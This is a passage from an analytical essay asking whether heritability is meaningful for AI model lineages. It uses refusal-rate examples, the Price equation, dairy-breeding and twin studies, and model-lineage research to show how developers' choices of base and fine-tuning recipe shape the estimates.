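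Heritability depends on what counts as the genotype. Suppose the models in the example, which score 90, 70, 70 and 50, act as teachers, and all their students start from the same fresh weights. Each student's score ends up half as far from 70 as its teacher's, plus or minus 5 points, so the students of the four teachers average 80, 70, 70 and 60. The variance between these averages is 50 and the total variance is 75. Heritability is therefore 50/75 = 0.67 if the genotype is the teacher, but zero if it is the starting weights, because every student has the same ones.

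In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) define a model's "DNA" from its behaviour, which avoids the choice between weights and data. They gave 305 models the same 600 prompts and converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then joined each model's lists and compressed the result by a random projection. Their definition requires the distance between two models' DNA to stay within fixed multiples of the distance between their behaviours. The method can compare models that have different architectures or secret weights.

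However, using this DNA as the genotype makes a heritability estimate circular. Wu and colleagues prove that models with similar DNA behave similarly, a property they call genetic determinism. This follows from the definition, since the DNA is a summary of behaviour. If the summary captures a trait accurately, nearly all of the trait's variance will count as genetic, whether it came from the base, the recipe or a teacher. The genetic share would then be close to 1 for both refusal and sentence length, and would not help anyone predict a derivative from its parent.

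### How biologists treat inheritance outside the genes

Biologists face similar cases because parents pass on more than DNA. *A Unified Approach to the Evolutionary Consequences of Genetic and Nongenetic Inheritance* (Day and Bonduriansky, 2011) gives each individual a genetic component, g, and a nongenetic component, h (not the h in h²). Genetic inheritance is the transmission of DNA sequences only. Nongenetic inheritance is the transmission of some element of the parent's phenotype or environment, such as nutrients, learned behaviour or chemical marks on the DNA. By this definition, distillation is nongenetic because the student learns from its teacher's outputs.

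Day and Bonduriansky give the two components separate rules of transmission and insert these into the Price equation, a general formula for change in a population's average. In their simplest case, the trait is the sum of a genetic component g and a nongenetic component h, and each generation acquires h afresh, as calves do with feed. In a second case, the mother's trait affects her offspring, whose nongenetic component averages m(g + h), where m is the strength of the effect. Because the mother's h includes anything she acquired during her life, part of it passes to her offspring.

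Their illustration shows that the same average trait value can come from very different mixes of genetic and nongenetic components. Selection favours a value of 5, and the population's average reaches 5 under either rule. When each generation acquires h afresh, the genetic component settles at an average of 4 and the nongenetic component at 1. With the maternal effect and m = 0.9, they settle at 0.5 and 4.5.

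The same method works for the refusal example. Let g be the founding base's contribution and h the first recipe's contribution, each either +10 or −10. The *retention factor*, t, is the fraction of the recipe's effect that survives one further step of derivation. If the base's contribution survives in full, a descendant scores 70 + g + th, plus or minus 5. The variance between founding bases is 100, the variance between immediate parents is 100 + 100t², and the total variance is 125 + 100t².

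| Retention factor, t | Total variance | Share of the founding base | Share of the immediate parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 225 | 0.44 | 0.89 |

When t = 0, acquired changes are lost at each step, as they would be under Weismann's barrier, and the two definitions of "genotype" agree. The definitions differ more as t rises, so the term is only as ambiguous as the amount of acquired change that models pass on, which an experiment can measure.

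*The Price Equation and Extended Inheritance* (Helanterä and Uller, 2010) classifies inheritance by its effect on a population rather than by the material that carries it. In vertical transmission, offspring receive traits from their parents. In induction, the environment causes a change between parent and offspring. In acquisition, traits come from individuals other than the parents or from outside sources, as in social learning or written instructions.

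All three occur in model lineages. Copying a parent's weights is vertical transmission, and fine-tuning on a new dataset is induction. Training on the outputs of a model from another lineage is acquisition, at least if the parent is the model that supplied the weights. Having a developer write examples of refusals by hand comes closest to what the biologists Eva Jablonka and Marion Lamb call symbolic inheritance, in which people can plan and construct what they pass on.

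A change can also move from one class to another. Helanterä and Uller argue that an induced trait can become stable and essentially part of vertical transmission, provided that conditions do not change. The effects of a fine-tuning set make the same move when someone copies the weights, even if conditions change. Helanterä and Uller also say that epigenetic inheritance weakens the resemblance between parent and offspring, but they compare the offspring with the parent's trait before the environment induced the change. If the parent's trait were measured after the change, the resemblance could be stronger. The difference between 0.44 and 0.89 comes from the same choice of reference point.

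### Three ways to settle the definition

We could define a model's genotype by convention. Biologists who treat genes as the only channel of inheritance do something similar, partly because only genes copy themselves faithfully over many generations. By that criterion, a model's genotype would be its immediate parent's weights rather than the founding base, since a computer copies the effects of fine-tuning as faithfully as it copies the base. Distillation would not count as inheritance.

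The founding base is also a problematic convention because it depends on where the records begin. Vo and colleagues, for example, started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was itself derived from a pretrained model. A convention still makes results comparable, and for models only one step from their base, the founding base and the immediate parent are the same. For deeper lineages, a figure is hard to interpret unless the researcher says which ancestor it refers to and how many steps back it is.

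A more radical option is to drop the division. Supporters of Developmental Systems Theory apply "inheritance" to any resource that is reliably present in successive generations and helps explain why they resemble each other. They object to separating these resources into channels because each one needs the others to have its effect. Likewise, an AI model's weights produce no text without a tokenizer and software to run them, and the effect of a dataset depends on the weights it modifies.

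But a developer can still change one thing at a time despite this dependence. Weights and datasets are separate files, so a laboratory can replace the base model and keep the same dataset. If researchers stopped distinguishing the two, they could no longer state the result of that replacement, which is often what a developer wants to know. The objection is a good reason not to call the weights the sole cause of a trait, but researchers still have reason to record where the weights and the data came from.

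The remaining option is to report a separate share for each of several channels. In the refusal example, the founding base accounts for 100 of the 225 units of variance, the first recipe for another 100 and the latest changes for 25, which gives shares of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11. A reader can recover both earlier answers from these figures, since the immediate parent's share is the sum of the first two before rounding. For the distilled students, the shares would be zero for the starting weights, 0.67 for the teacher and 0.33 for the remaining variation. This is the best of the three options when the records are good enough, because it doesn't force a researcher to call a developer's earlier decision either genetic or environmental.

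Dividing the variance between channels requires the channels to be separable in the data. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Griesemer and colleagues defend the idea of channels against Developmental Systems Theory by arguing that channels can be physically distinct even if they are not statistically independent. This justifies talking about a weight channel and a data channel, but not adding up their shares. The figures 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11 account for all the variance only because both bases received both recipes equally often and responded to them in the same way. If developers had given recipe 1 mostly to base A, some of the variance would come from the pairing itself, and no definition of the genotype would determine which channel it belonged to.

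## How developers' choices set the estimate

The worked table pairs each recipe with each base equally often. Real developers pair them for their own reasons, and their choices can move the base's share of the variance almost anywhere between 0 and 1, even if every base and recipe keeps the same effect.

### Matching recipes to bases

In the table, base A scores 90 with recipe 1 and 70 with recipe 2, while base B scores 70 and 50. Suppose half of all derivatives come from each base, and developers who want a strict model tend to pick both the stricter base and the stricter recipe. Say 90% of A's derivatives then use recipe 1, and 90% of B's use recipe 2.

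A's family then averages 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 70 = 88, and B's averages 52. Both averages are 18 points from the overall mean of 70, so the variance between families is 18² = 324. Of all the models, 45% score 90, 45% score 50 and 10% score 70, so the total variance is 0.9 × 20² = 360. The base therefore accounts for 324/360 = 0.90 of the variance.

Developers might also use recipes to compensate for the base. They could train the permissive base B to refuse more, and base A to refuse less because its users complain about needless refusals. If they do this 90% of the time, the families average 72 and 68, and the share falls to 4/40 = 0.10.

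| Pairing | Mean of A's family | Mean of B's family | Variance between families | Total variance | Share of the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 88 | 52 | 324 | 360 | 0.90 |
| Even | 80 | 60 | 100 | 200 | 0.50 |
| Compensating | 72 | 68 | 4 | 40 | 0.10 |

In all three populations, replacing base A with base B while keeping the same recipe lowers the score by 20 points. The choice of base therefore matters to a developer even when its share is only 0.10.

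A short derivation gives the share for any degree of matching. Let b be +1 for base A and −1 for base B, and let c be +1 for recipe 1 and −1 for recipe 2. Every score in the table equals 70 + 10b + 10c. Because both bases and both recipes are equally common, the correlation r between base and recipe is the average of b × c. In the matching population, r = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The total variance is

V = 100 + 100 + 2 × 100r = 200(1 + r)

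The term 2 × 100r is twice the base-recipe covariance, the counterpart of 2Cov(G,E) in the geneticists' formula. The average value of c in a family is rb, so the family means are 70 + 10(1 + r)b and their variance is 100(1 + r)². Dividing this by the total gives

share of the base = (1 + r)/2

The formula works for any r above −1. At exactly −1, every model scores 70 and there is no variance to divide.

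It also assumes that bases and recipes have effects of the same size. If the base raises or lowers the score by β and the recipe raises or lowers it by γ, the share is (β + rγ)²/(β² + γ² + 2rβγ). When the recipe has the larger effect, compensation can completely cancel the base's effect on the family averages. With β = 10, γ = 20 and r = −0.5, the two families have the same average and the share is zero.

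The textbook ratio V(G)/V(P) doesn't solve the problem. V(G) is 100 in all three populations, so the ratio is 100/360 = 0.28 with matching and 100/40 = 2.5 with compensation. A share can't exceed 1, but this ratio does because the negative covariance makes the total variance smaller than the genetic variance.

### Matched environments in cattle and people

When farmers reserve the best feed or housing for their most valuable cows, dairy breeders call this kind of matching "preferential treatment". They discovered it because some bulls' daughters did not perform as they had expected from the records of the bulls' mothers.

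Dassonneville, Baur and colleagues (2012), in *Inclusion of cow records in genomic evaluations and impact on bias*, measured the effect in three French breeds. They compared 11,884 elite females that breeding companies had paid to genotype with 7,032 cows chosen more or less at random from commercial herds. They estimated the cows' breeding values from the records of bulls' daughters, then again with the cows' own records added. Among Normande cows, adding their own milk records raised the estimates by 0.41 genetic standard deviations (about 240 kg of milk) in the elite group and by 0.12 in the random group. The elite group's estimates also rose more in the other two breeds (0.29 against 0.14 and 0.17 against 0.06).

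The study used the number of cells in the milk as a comparison, because preferential treatment is unlikely to distort this measure of udder health. For this trait, the two groups differed by 0.05 or less in every breed. The comparison isn't perfect, because milk yield is more heritable than cell count (0.30 against 0.15), so a cow's own record affects the estimate for milk yield more. But this doesn't explain why elite cows gained more than ordinary cows on the same trait, so preferential treatment is the likely cause. The study measured errors in breeding values, not in heritability, but both errors come from mistaking the effects of good feed for those of good genes.

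Breeders correct for this covariance because a cow's daughter inherits her genes but not her feed. In the Canadian Dairy Network's *Steps to Reduce Bias*, the adjustment lowered the national index of several top-ranked cows by 200 to 450 points. Similarly, when a developer applies a new recipe to base A, the new model gets A's weights but not the recipe that other developers usually apply to them.

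In people, an environment can match a trait because the trait helps create the environment. Dickens and Flynn (2001), in *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects*, used this idea to explain a puzzle about intelligence tests. Studies of relatives attributed about 75% of the variance in IQ to genes, yet average scores had risen by 9 to 20 points in a generation, far too fast for genetic change. By a method the psychologist Arthur Jensen developed, if environment explained the rise, the new generation's average environment would have to be better than 99.9% of environments in the previous one.

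Their explanation is that people with a small genetic advantage end up in better environments for that ability. For example, a child who is slightly taller and quicker than average plays more basketball, gets into the school team and receives coaching. The practice and coaching improve the child's game far more than the initial advantage did. Identical twins raised apart go through the same process in different towns, so twin studies count the effects of practice and coaching as genetic. Dickens told Scientific American that heritability is therefore not very useful for thinking about the direct impact of genes on IQ.

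The refusal example can reproduce this puzzle. Suppose the two bases differ by only 4 points, while the recipes still differ by 20. With even assignment, the base's share is 4/104 = 0.04. If developers match the stricter recipe to the stricter base 90% of the time, the share rises to 100/136 = 0.74. Yet if every developer switched to the stricter recipe and kept the same base, average refusals would still rise by 10 points.

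Sauce and Matzel argue more generally that standard estimates miss much of the interplay between genes and environment and so inflate genetic effects. They are right about positive matching, but compensation makes the estimates understate genetic effects, as with the share of 0.10.

For IQ, the evidence of matching is indirect. Critics objected that Dickens and Flynn had not shown that the correlation between genes and environment is large or that it increases with age. Brookings' *A Response to Recent Critics of Dickens and Flynn* (2016) replies that the heritability of IQ increases with age, as it would if the correlation grew, and that Jensen himself had explained the increase this way. The increase is fairly weak evidence, because it was one of the facts that Dickens and Flynn's model was meant to explain. For AI models, a recipe consists of files and settings, so if developers publish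 them, anyone can count which recipes go with which bases and calculate r directly.

### Crediting the genotype with its environment

Knowing r does not settle whether the covariance should count towards heritability. Dairy breeders remove it as a bias, but Lynch and Bourrat (2017) argue in *Interpreting Heritability Causally* that it should count whenever the genotype causes the environment.

Lynch and Bourrat begin with a standard classification of gene-environment covariance. It is *passive* when parents supply both a child's genes and home, *reactive* when other people respond to a trait that the child's genes influence, and *active* when the child seeks out an environment. In a well-known thought experiment about reactive covariance, a country refuses to send red-haired children to school, so genes for red hair lower reading scores. For active covariance, Lynch and Bourrat imagine a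 gene that makes some children enjoy the musty smell of books. These children read more and later do better on IQ tests.

Critics of heritability widely agree that the red-haired children's scores have an environmental cause, but some researchers would call the book lovers' scores genetic. Lynch and Bourrat object that both cases have the same causal structure, in which a genetic difference changes part of the environment, which in turn changes the trait. They suspect that blame explains the different reactions, because the red-hair case includes people who behave badly. They cite an experiment by Mark Alicke in which participants judged what had caused a speeding driver's crash. Participants named the driver as the cause much less often if another person was partly at fault than if, for instance, a tree branch had hidden a stop sign.

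The philosophers Ned Block and Gerald Dworkin would count only genetic effects that stay inside the body. Lynch and Bourrat reply that nobody has explained why the boundary of the body should matter, and that this rule would exclude traits such as extroversion, which people express by engaging with their surroundings. They also reject the idea that an effect is environmental whenever a change in the environment could prevent it. People with phenylketonuria (PKU) cannot break down phenylalanine, a component of protein, and a special diet can prevent the resulting brain damage. Doctors prescribe the diet because of the gene, so this too is reactive covariance, yet people still call PKU a genetic disease.

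Lynch and Bourrat therefore divide the environment into E₁, which the genotype causes, and E₂, which is independent of it. They define heritability as

H² = [V(G) + 2Cov(G,E₁)]/V(P)

Passive covariance stays out, because it is the parents' genes and not the child's own that shape the home.

In the matching population, the base adds or subtracts 10 points. If the base also causes the choice of recipe, it contributes another 8 points on average through the recipe. Cov(G,E₁) is then 10 × 8 = 80, and the formula gives (100 + 160)/360 = 0.72. But in the compensating population the formula gives (100 − 160)/40 = −1.5, and a share of variance can't be negative.

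The formula is wrong because it omits the variance of E₁, which is 8² = 64. By Lynch and Bourrat's argument, this variance should count as genetic, since the genotype causes it. Including it gives 324/360 = 0.90 for matching and 4/40 = 0.10 for compensation, the same figures as the comparison of families. The omission also affects their PKU example, because a diet that makes up for a harmful gene has a negative covariance with it.

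With this correction, their rule is consistent, and they are right that a person's involvement doesn't by itself make an effect environmental. AI models are a harder test of the rule because a third party, the developer, nearly always does the matching. A developer can pair recipe 1 with base A for several reasons.

| Why developers pair recipe 1 with base A | Do the base weights cause the choice of recipe? | Heritability under the corrected rule |
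|---|---|---|
| They test each base and choose a recipe to suit its refusal rate | Yes | 0.90 |
| They want a strict model and choose both parts for that purpose | No | 0.28 |
| They already own dataset 1 and look for a base that suits it | No | 0.28 |
| A's licence allows commercial use, and companies prefer recipe 1 | No | 0.28 |

The figure of 0.28 is V(G)/V(P), because Lynch and Bourrat exclude the covariance when its cause lies outside the genotype. Developers who choose the weights and the recipe for the same purpose resemble the parents in passive covariance, since one cause affects both. In the licence case, the cause is a legal document that comes with the weights but isn't part of them.

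All four populations contain the same scores, so heritability would depend on developers' motives, which researchers can't learn from the scores. A researcher could investigate these motives by secretly giving some developers B's weights under A's name. If those developers tested the model and changed their recipe, the weights would be a cause of the recipe in the interventionist sense, meaning that changing the weights changes the recipe. Asking developers what they tested before they chose a recipe would be easier but less reliable.

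The answer matters if a company withdraws base A and developers who used it switch to B. If they choose recipes in response to the weights, as in the first row, refusals among their models will fall by 36 points on average, from a family mean of 88 to one of 52. The change of weights accounts for 20 of these points and the change of recipes for 16. If they keep their recipes, refusals will fall by only 20 points. Lynch and Bourrat's rule therefore suits forecasts in which developers are free to change their recipes, but it would overstate the fall for a developer who has already settled on one.

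In *Heritability and causal reasoning*, Lynch (2017) traces disagreements over such cases to different ideas of the trait. Here, one person might mean how much a set of weights tends to refuse under a given recipe, and another might mean how much the finished products built on those weights refuse. The base effect of 20 points measures the trait in the weights, and the difference of 36 points measures it in the products, whatever the developers' motives.

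### The range of recipes in use

Assigning recipes evenly to the bases makes the covariance zero, but the base's share of the variance still depends on which recipes developers write. If they all use recipe 1, every derivative of A scores 90 and every derivative of B scores 70, so the base's share is 1.

Now suppose they replace recipe 2 with one that removes most refusals, so that A scores 30 and B scores 10. The recipe averages are 60 points apart, so each is 30 points from the overall average. The recipe variance is 30² = 900, and the base's share of the variance is 100/(100 + 900) = 0.10. A still scores 20 points more than B under either recipe.

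The base's share of the variance also changes as a recipe becomes more popular. If a fraction p of developers use recipe 1 and the rest use recipe 2, regardless of the base, the recipe variance is 400p(1 − p). The base's share is 1 before anyone adopts recipe 1, falls to 0.74 when 10% have adopted it and to 0.50 when half have, and then rises back to 1 as the last developers switch. Yearly estimates of heritability would therefore halve and recover even if the base models stayed the same.

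In *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna describe the same pattern in human societies. A new practice first makes people's environments more varied, then more alike once nearly everyone has adopted it. Their clearest evidence is a study of twins learning to read, in which the heritability of reading and spelling scores in kindergarten was 0.84 in Australia but only 0.33 in Sweden and Norway. A year later, the figures were 0.80 and 0.79.

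Australian children must learn to read in kindergarten, while Scandinavian schools wait until the following year. Before then, how much a Scandinavian child can read depends heavily on the parents. School gives all the children similar instruction, much as a common recipe gives derivative models similar training, so genes account for more of the remaining differences. Australia and Scandinavia differ in many other ways, but the Scandinavian heritability estimate rose just when reading lessons began. The share of variance due to the home fell by almost the same amount, which also supports this explanation.

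Culture can also change the effect of a gene. Uchiyama and colleagues give the example of sunscreen, which makes genes for pale skin matter less as a cause of skin cancer. Sunscreen should therefore lower the heritability of skin cancer, although they know of no study that has tested this. Similarly, a recipe that trained every base to refuse 95% of harmful requests would reduce the base effect to zero. A new recipe can therefore alter heritability by changing either the variance around a constant base effect or the effect itself.

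The estimate can vary widely even within one breed and one country. Dechow and Norman (2007), in *Within-Herd Heritability Estimated with Daughter–Parent Regression for Yield and Somatic Cell Score*, compared Holstein cows with their mothers in hundreds of American herds. The heritability of milk yield averaged 0.35, but individual herds ranged from 0.04 to 0.67. Some of this range comes from chance in small herds, but the 45 largest herds, each with at least 671 cows, still ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. Comparing the cows with their fathers instead gave an average of only 0.24. These figures support Uchiyama and colleagues' conclusion that a trait has no single heritability for researchers to discover.

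### Fixed and random effects

The calculations so far have treated A and B as the only bases that exist. Whether the results extend to other bases depends on how a researcher chose these two, just as extending the breeder's results to other bulls depended on how the 50 were chosen.

Plant breeders have the same problem when they cross a set of parent lines with one another, a design called a diallel. They use it to estimate how well each line's offspring do on average (its *general combining ability*) and how far a particular cross departs from what its parents' averages predict (*specific combining ability*). Griffing (1956), in *Concept of General and Specific Combining Ability*, set out eight analyses, one for each combination of four versions of the design and two assumptions about how the breeder obtained the parents.

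When lines are chosen deliberately, statisticians treat their effects as *fixed* and can identify the best of those lines. They can estimate a trait's heritability in the wider population only when the lines are chosen at random and their effects are treated as *random*.

In the even version of the refusal example, the same four scores can give different shares for the base, depending on whether the bases and recipes are treated as fixed or random. If A and B are fixed, the variance between them is 10² = 100. If a researcher drew them at random from a long list of bases, the best estimate of the variance on that list is (10² + 10²)/(2 − 1) = 200. The divisor is one less than the number of bases because two draws usually lie closer to their own average than to the average of the list. If the bases are random and the recipes are fixed, with a variance of 100, the share of the base is 200/300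 = 0.67. If the recipes are random too, their variance is also 200, and the share is 0.5.

An estimate based on two random bases would also be extremely uncertain. If the base effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for their variance runs from about 40 to well above 2,500, the largest variance percentages can have. A useful estimate would need many more bases.

Random effects are a reasonable assumption for base models that a researcher picks at random. The assumption is harder to justify for recipes, because there is no complete list of possible recipes and a developer can always write one far outside the existing range. A researcher could instead sample from the recipes that developers applied to public models in a particular year, but the resulting heritability would reflect only developers' habits that year. If a laboratory writes its own recipes, the effects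 are fixed and the share of variance depends on which recipes it includes. The finding that A refuses 20 points more than B under both recipes is still valid, and it doesn't assume a population of recipes.

### Predicting a model from its relatives

A defender of heritability could reply that breeders value it for prediction, and that ancestry predicts how models perform. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, using 2,934 models from Hugging Face and about 21,000 questions from six benchmarks. They took lineage from the descriptions and configuration files that developers publish with their models.

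Tamura and colleagues' simplest method predicts a model's answer to each question by averaging the results of its close relatives. Their main method represents each model and each question as a list of numbers, and calculates the probability of a correct answer from the two lists. It fits these numbers to known results but adds a penalty when a parent and its offspring have very different lists, so related models tend to get similar predictions. They compared both methods with a neural network that used each model's size, architecture and type, but not its lineage. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual performance.

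| Models | Main method | Average of relatives | Without lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived from Qwen2.5-7B | 0.719 | 0.367 | 0.460 |
| All models | 0.579 | 0.523 | 0.256 |

Lineage evidently contains useful information, particularly when models come from many different families, but this doesn't show how much of that information comes from the base. All the models in the Qwen group have the same founding base, so differences between founding bases account for none of the variance among them. The predictions for this group must rely on closer relatives, whose weights already include the effects of earlier recipes, and on patterns in the answers. Tamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they treated every link alike, whatever the developer had done to the parent.

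A more accurate prediction would not solve this problem. If a researcher predicts every refusal score from the average of the model's family, the correlation between prediction and score is the square root of the base's share of the variance. The correlation is 0.95 in the matching population, 0.71 in the even one and 0.32 in the compensating one. Lineage would look like an excellent predictor in the matching population and a poor one in the compensating population, although the base effect is 20 points in both.

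The same difficulty affects comparisons between traits. Within the Qwen family, the average score of a model's relatives correlated with its actual score at 0.612 on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, but only at 0.175 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Tamura and colleagues infer that fine-tuning and merging change instruction-following more than they change complex reasoning. However, the test group had only 18 models, so the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.20 to 0.84 for MuSR and −0.32 to 0.59 for IFEval. In the experiment with all the models, the two correlations were nearly equal (0.379 and 0.373).

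Even if the difference within the Qwen family is real, it might reflect developers' goals. Many developers train models specifically to follow instructions, and they use very different data. If few of them try to improve the kind of reasoning that MuSR measures, their recipes will vary less in their effect on it, and related models will have more similar scores. A model's relatives would then predict its reasoning score better than its instruction-following score, even if both traits were equally easy to change.

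Predictions from lineage are useful as long as developers pair bases and recipes as they did in the data, but they fail when a developer chooses an unusual pairing. In the matching population, the family average predicts a score of 52 for a model derived from B, but B with recipe 1 scores 70. A researcher who had applied both recipes to both bases would already have known that score.

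## When offspring are all pushed in the same direction

The two recipes in the worked table moved scores in opposite directions, so the average stayed at 70. But developers often want similar things, so their models may all differ from the parent models in the same way. This *directional change* can raise or lower a trait throughout a population without affecting an estimate of heritability, which concerns only the differences between models.

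### Siblings more alike than parent and child

Laufer and colleagues conducted the largest study to find directional change among models, treating each model's metadata as its DNA. On Hugging Face, metadata is a short structured text that lists a model's licence, task, languages, software library and similar tags. The researchers counted the words in each text, gave more weight to words that few models use, and calculated how similar the weighted counts were between models. They also used two other similarity measures, and applied all three to model cards, the longer pages on which developers describe their models. All six analyses showed the same general pattern.

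Fine-tuned models from one family were more alike than models picked at random, as we would expect if models inherit traits. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more like each other than like the parent.

Random mutation would make children more similar to their parent than to each other. Suppose a parent has 100 tags and each child replaces 10 of them at random. A child then shares 90 tags with its parent but only about 81 with a sibling, because the siblings have mostly replaced different tags. If all the children make the same 10 replacements, they still share 90 tags with the parent but share all 100 with each other.

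The same reasoning applies to trait scores. If the change from parent to child has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the children's changes are independent apart from this shared mean, then the mean squared difference is μ² + σ² between parent and child and 2σ² between siblings. Siblings are therefore closer to each other than to their parent when |μ| is larger than σ. For example, if children score 20 points below their parent on average, with a standard deviation of 5, the mean squared difference is 425 between parent and child and 50 between siblings. Similarity between texts is a different measure, but the finding suggests that the changes children share outweigh those specific to each child.

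The result mainly describes large families. A parent with 500 children has 124,750 pairs of siblings, while 100 parents with five children each have only 1,000 pairs in total. Laufer and colleagues sampled families in proportion to their number of sibling pairs. The sampling does not bias the comparison, because they measured both kinds of similarity within the same groups of one parent and two children. But a few very popular base models could account for most of the pattern.

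Their analysis of licences shows the direction of change more clearly. The child's licence differed from its parent's in 14.98% of 320,065 comparisons. Laufer and colleagues then ranked the 20 most common licences to put as many of these changes as possible in the same direction. If developers switched from one licence to another as often as they switched back, any ranking would put about half of the changes in the same direction. The best ranking put 84% of them in the same direction.

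Most licence changes are from restrictive or commercial licences, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, to more open ones. Gemma's terms forbid certain uses, such as generating pornography, but derivatives that change their licence most often adopt Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such restrictions. Other tags also tend to change in one direction. The listed task changed in 23% of comparisons, and 95% of those changes were consistent with a single ranking of tasks. Lists of supported languages tended to shrink towards English alone.

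However, these "genes" are descriptions of models, not their behaviour. A developer can change a model's licence without changing its weights, and a model whose page lists only English may still answer in French as well as its parent does. Software can also make siblings look alike. About 30% of derivative models have cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", and a child's card is on average about half as long as its parent's. If a popular fine-tuning tool fills in the same template each time, siblings will have similar descriptions even if training has changed their behaviour in opposite ways.

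Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine weights and that changes to the platform can look like changes in the models. The study is therefore good evidence of directional change in how developers label and license their models. It provides no evidence about traits such as refusal. To study those, a researcher would need to score each model and its parent.

### A uniform fall and a pull toward a target

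If refusal scores did show the same pattern, the effect on heritability would depend on how the scores shifted. Suppose fine-tuning on unrelated tasks lowers every model's refusal rate by 20 points. Parents that refuse 60% and 90% of harmful requests then have derivatives that refuse 40% and 70%. The gap between the families is still 30 points, so the parent-offspring slope is 30/30 = 1.

On the usual interpretation, refusal is perfectly heritable in this population. Yet after two more rounds, the descendants of the first parent refuse nothing and those of the second refuse only 30%. The regression slope across all three rounds is still 1, but the intercept is −20. Geneticists estimate heritability from the slope alone, so the estimate omits the entire loss.

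Now suppose developers have a particular refusal rate in mind and train each model until it is close to that target. If z is the parent's score, T the target and k the fraction of the gap that training closes, the offspring's score is

z′ = z + k(T − z) = (1 − k)z + kT

The slope is 1 − k. With k = 0.8 and T = 95, the parent at 60 is 35 points short of the target and its offspring gain 28, while the parent at 90 is 5 points short and its offspring gain 4.

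| | Parents | After a uniform fall of 20 | After a pull toward 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive family | 60 | 40 | 88 |
| Strict family | 90 | 70 | 94 |
| Average | 75 | 55 | 91 |
| Parent-offspring slope | | 1 | 0.2 |

The slope of 0.2 suggests that refusal is barely heritable, although every derivative refuses more than its parent did. The slope is low because the difference between the families shrinks from 30 points to 6, and it would shrink to 1.2 after another round. Someone who wants derivatives to keep refusing harmful requests would much prefer the population with the lower slope.

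The pull also makes the standard estimators disagree. Suppose each derivative lands 3 points above or below its family's average with equal probability. The variance between families is 3² = 9 and the variance within them is also 9, so the parent accounts for half of the variance, while the slope is still 0.2. These two figures can agree in a stable population, where parents and offspring vary equally, but here the variance falls from 225 among the parents to 18 among the offspring.

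We can't tell from the sibling pattern in the metadata which kind of change occurred, because both kinds move the children of one parent together. The change in licences looks more like a pull, since Gemma derivatives and Llama derivatives both tend to end up with the same few open licences, and the differences between the families disappear.

The average change alone doesn't always show a pull toward a target. If the target were 75, the parents at 60 and 90 would have offspring at 72 and 78. The average change would be zero, but the slope would again be 0.2.

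Errors in measuring the parents can produce the same pattern. A parent with an unusually high test score probably scored that high partly by chance, so its offspring will tend to score lower even if training has no effect on the trait. If a quarter of the variance in the parents' scores is measurement error, the slope will be 0.75 even without any pull. Researchers can estimate the error by testing each parent on two separate sets of questions, and then correct the slope.

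### Guided variation

Researchers who study human culture call this kind of change *guided variation*. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled it in 1985 as a process in which people acquire a trait from others, improve it through their own learning and pass on the improved version. For example, a potter might copy a neighbour's jug and adjust the spout until it pours well, and an apprentice might then copy the adjusted jug. *Pursuing Darwin's curious parallel* (Mesoudi, 2017) lists the processes of genetic and cultural evolution side by side and shows no genetic counterpart to guided variation.

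Fine-tuning fits this description well. A developer copies a parent's weights, trains the copy toward a target and releases it for others to copy. The main difference is that the potter guides their own changes by trial and error, whereas a model's target comes from the developer's data and tests.

Guided variation can change a population without selection. Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, simulated a trait that ranges from 0 to 100 and starts at about 10. In the version with selection, newcomers sometimes copied the highest-scoring member of the previous generation, then changed the trait slightly at random. In the version with guided variation, they copied someone at random, but their changes tended to be upward. The average rose to its maximum in both versions, so a rising average does not show which process caused it.

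Selection worked faster in larger populations, which contain more variation to choose from, while biased changes worked at the same speed in populations of any size. In principle, one could use this difference to find out why a trait is spreading, but Mesoudi warns that estimates of population size are often unreliable. The test would be even harder for public AI models, because the number of models has grown while developers' methods have changed.

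Historical evidence can sometimes separate the two. The sound holes of violins developed gradually from circles in the 10th century to the f-shape of the 18th, which greatly improved the sound. The change was slow enough to have come from small errors in manufacture, with makers copying the violins that happened to sound better. When two makers in the early 19th century designed new shapes on scientific principles, their violins sounded worse. Blood-letting, in contrast, seems to have spread because retelling itself favoured the practice. In experiments, people who retold stories about accidental cuts sometimes turned them into stories about blood-letting.

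The failed violins also show that deliberate design doesn't guarantee change in the intended direction. Researchers should therefore estimate a recipe's target from the scores of the models it produces, rather than from the developer's description.

### The Price equation

Researchers can use developers' records to compare each derivative AI model with its own parent, which separates selection from directional change more directly. The Price equation makes this separation for any population in which every offspring has a known parent.

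Let z be a parent's score, w the number of derivatives it leaves and d the average change from that parent to its derivatives. E stands for an average over all the parents, and a bar marks the average of a single quantity. A parent with more derivatives counts for more in the next generation, whose average is

z̄′ = E[w(z + d)]/w̄ = E(wz)/w̄ + E(wd)/w̄

By the definition of covariance, E(wz) = Cov(w,z) + w̄z̄. Substituting this and subtracting the parents' average, z̄, gives

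z̄′ − z̄ = Cov(w,z)/w̄ + E(wd)/w̄

The covariance is the *selection term*, which is positive when high-scoring parents have more derivatives. The other part is the *transmission term*, the average change from a parent to its derivatives, with each parent weighted by its number of derivatives.

Suppose the parent that scores 90 has three derivatives and the parent that scores 60 has one. All four are pulled toward 95 as before, so they score 94, 94, 94 and 88. Their average is 92.5, which is 17.5 points above the parents' average of 75.

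- **Selection:** E(wz) is (3 × 90 + 1 × 60)/2 = 165 and w̄z̄ is 2 × 75 = 150, so the covariance is 15. Dividing by the average of two derivatives per parent gives 7.5.
- **Transmission:** E(wd) is (3 × 4 + 1 × 28)/2 = 20. Dividing by two gives 10.

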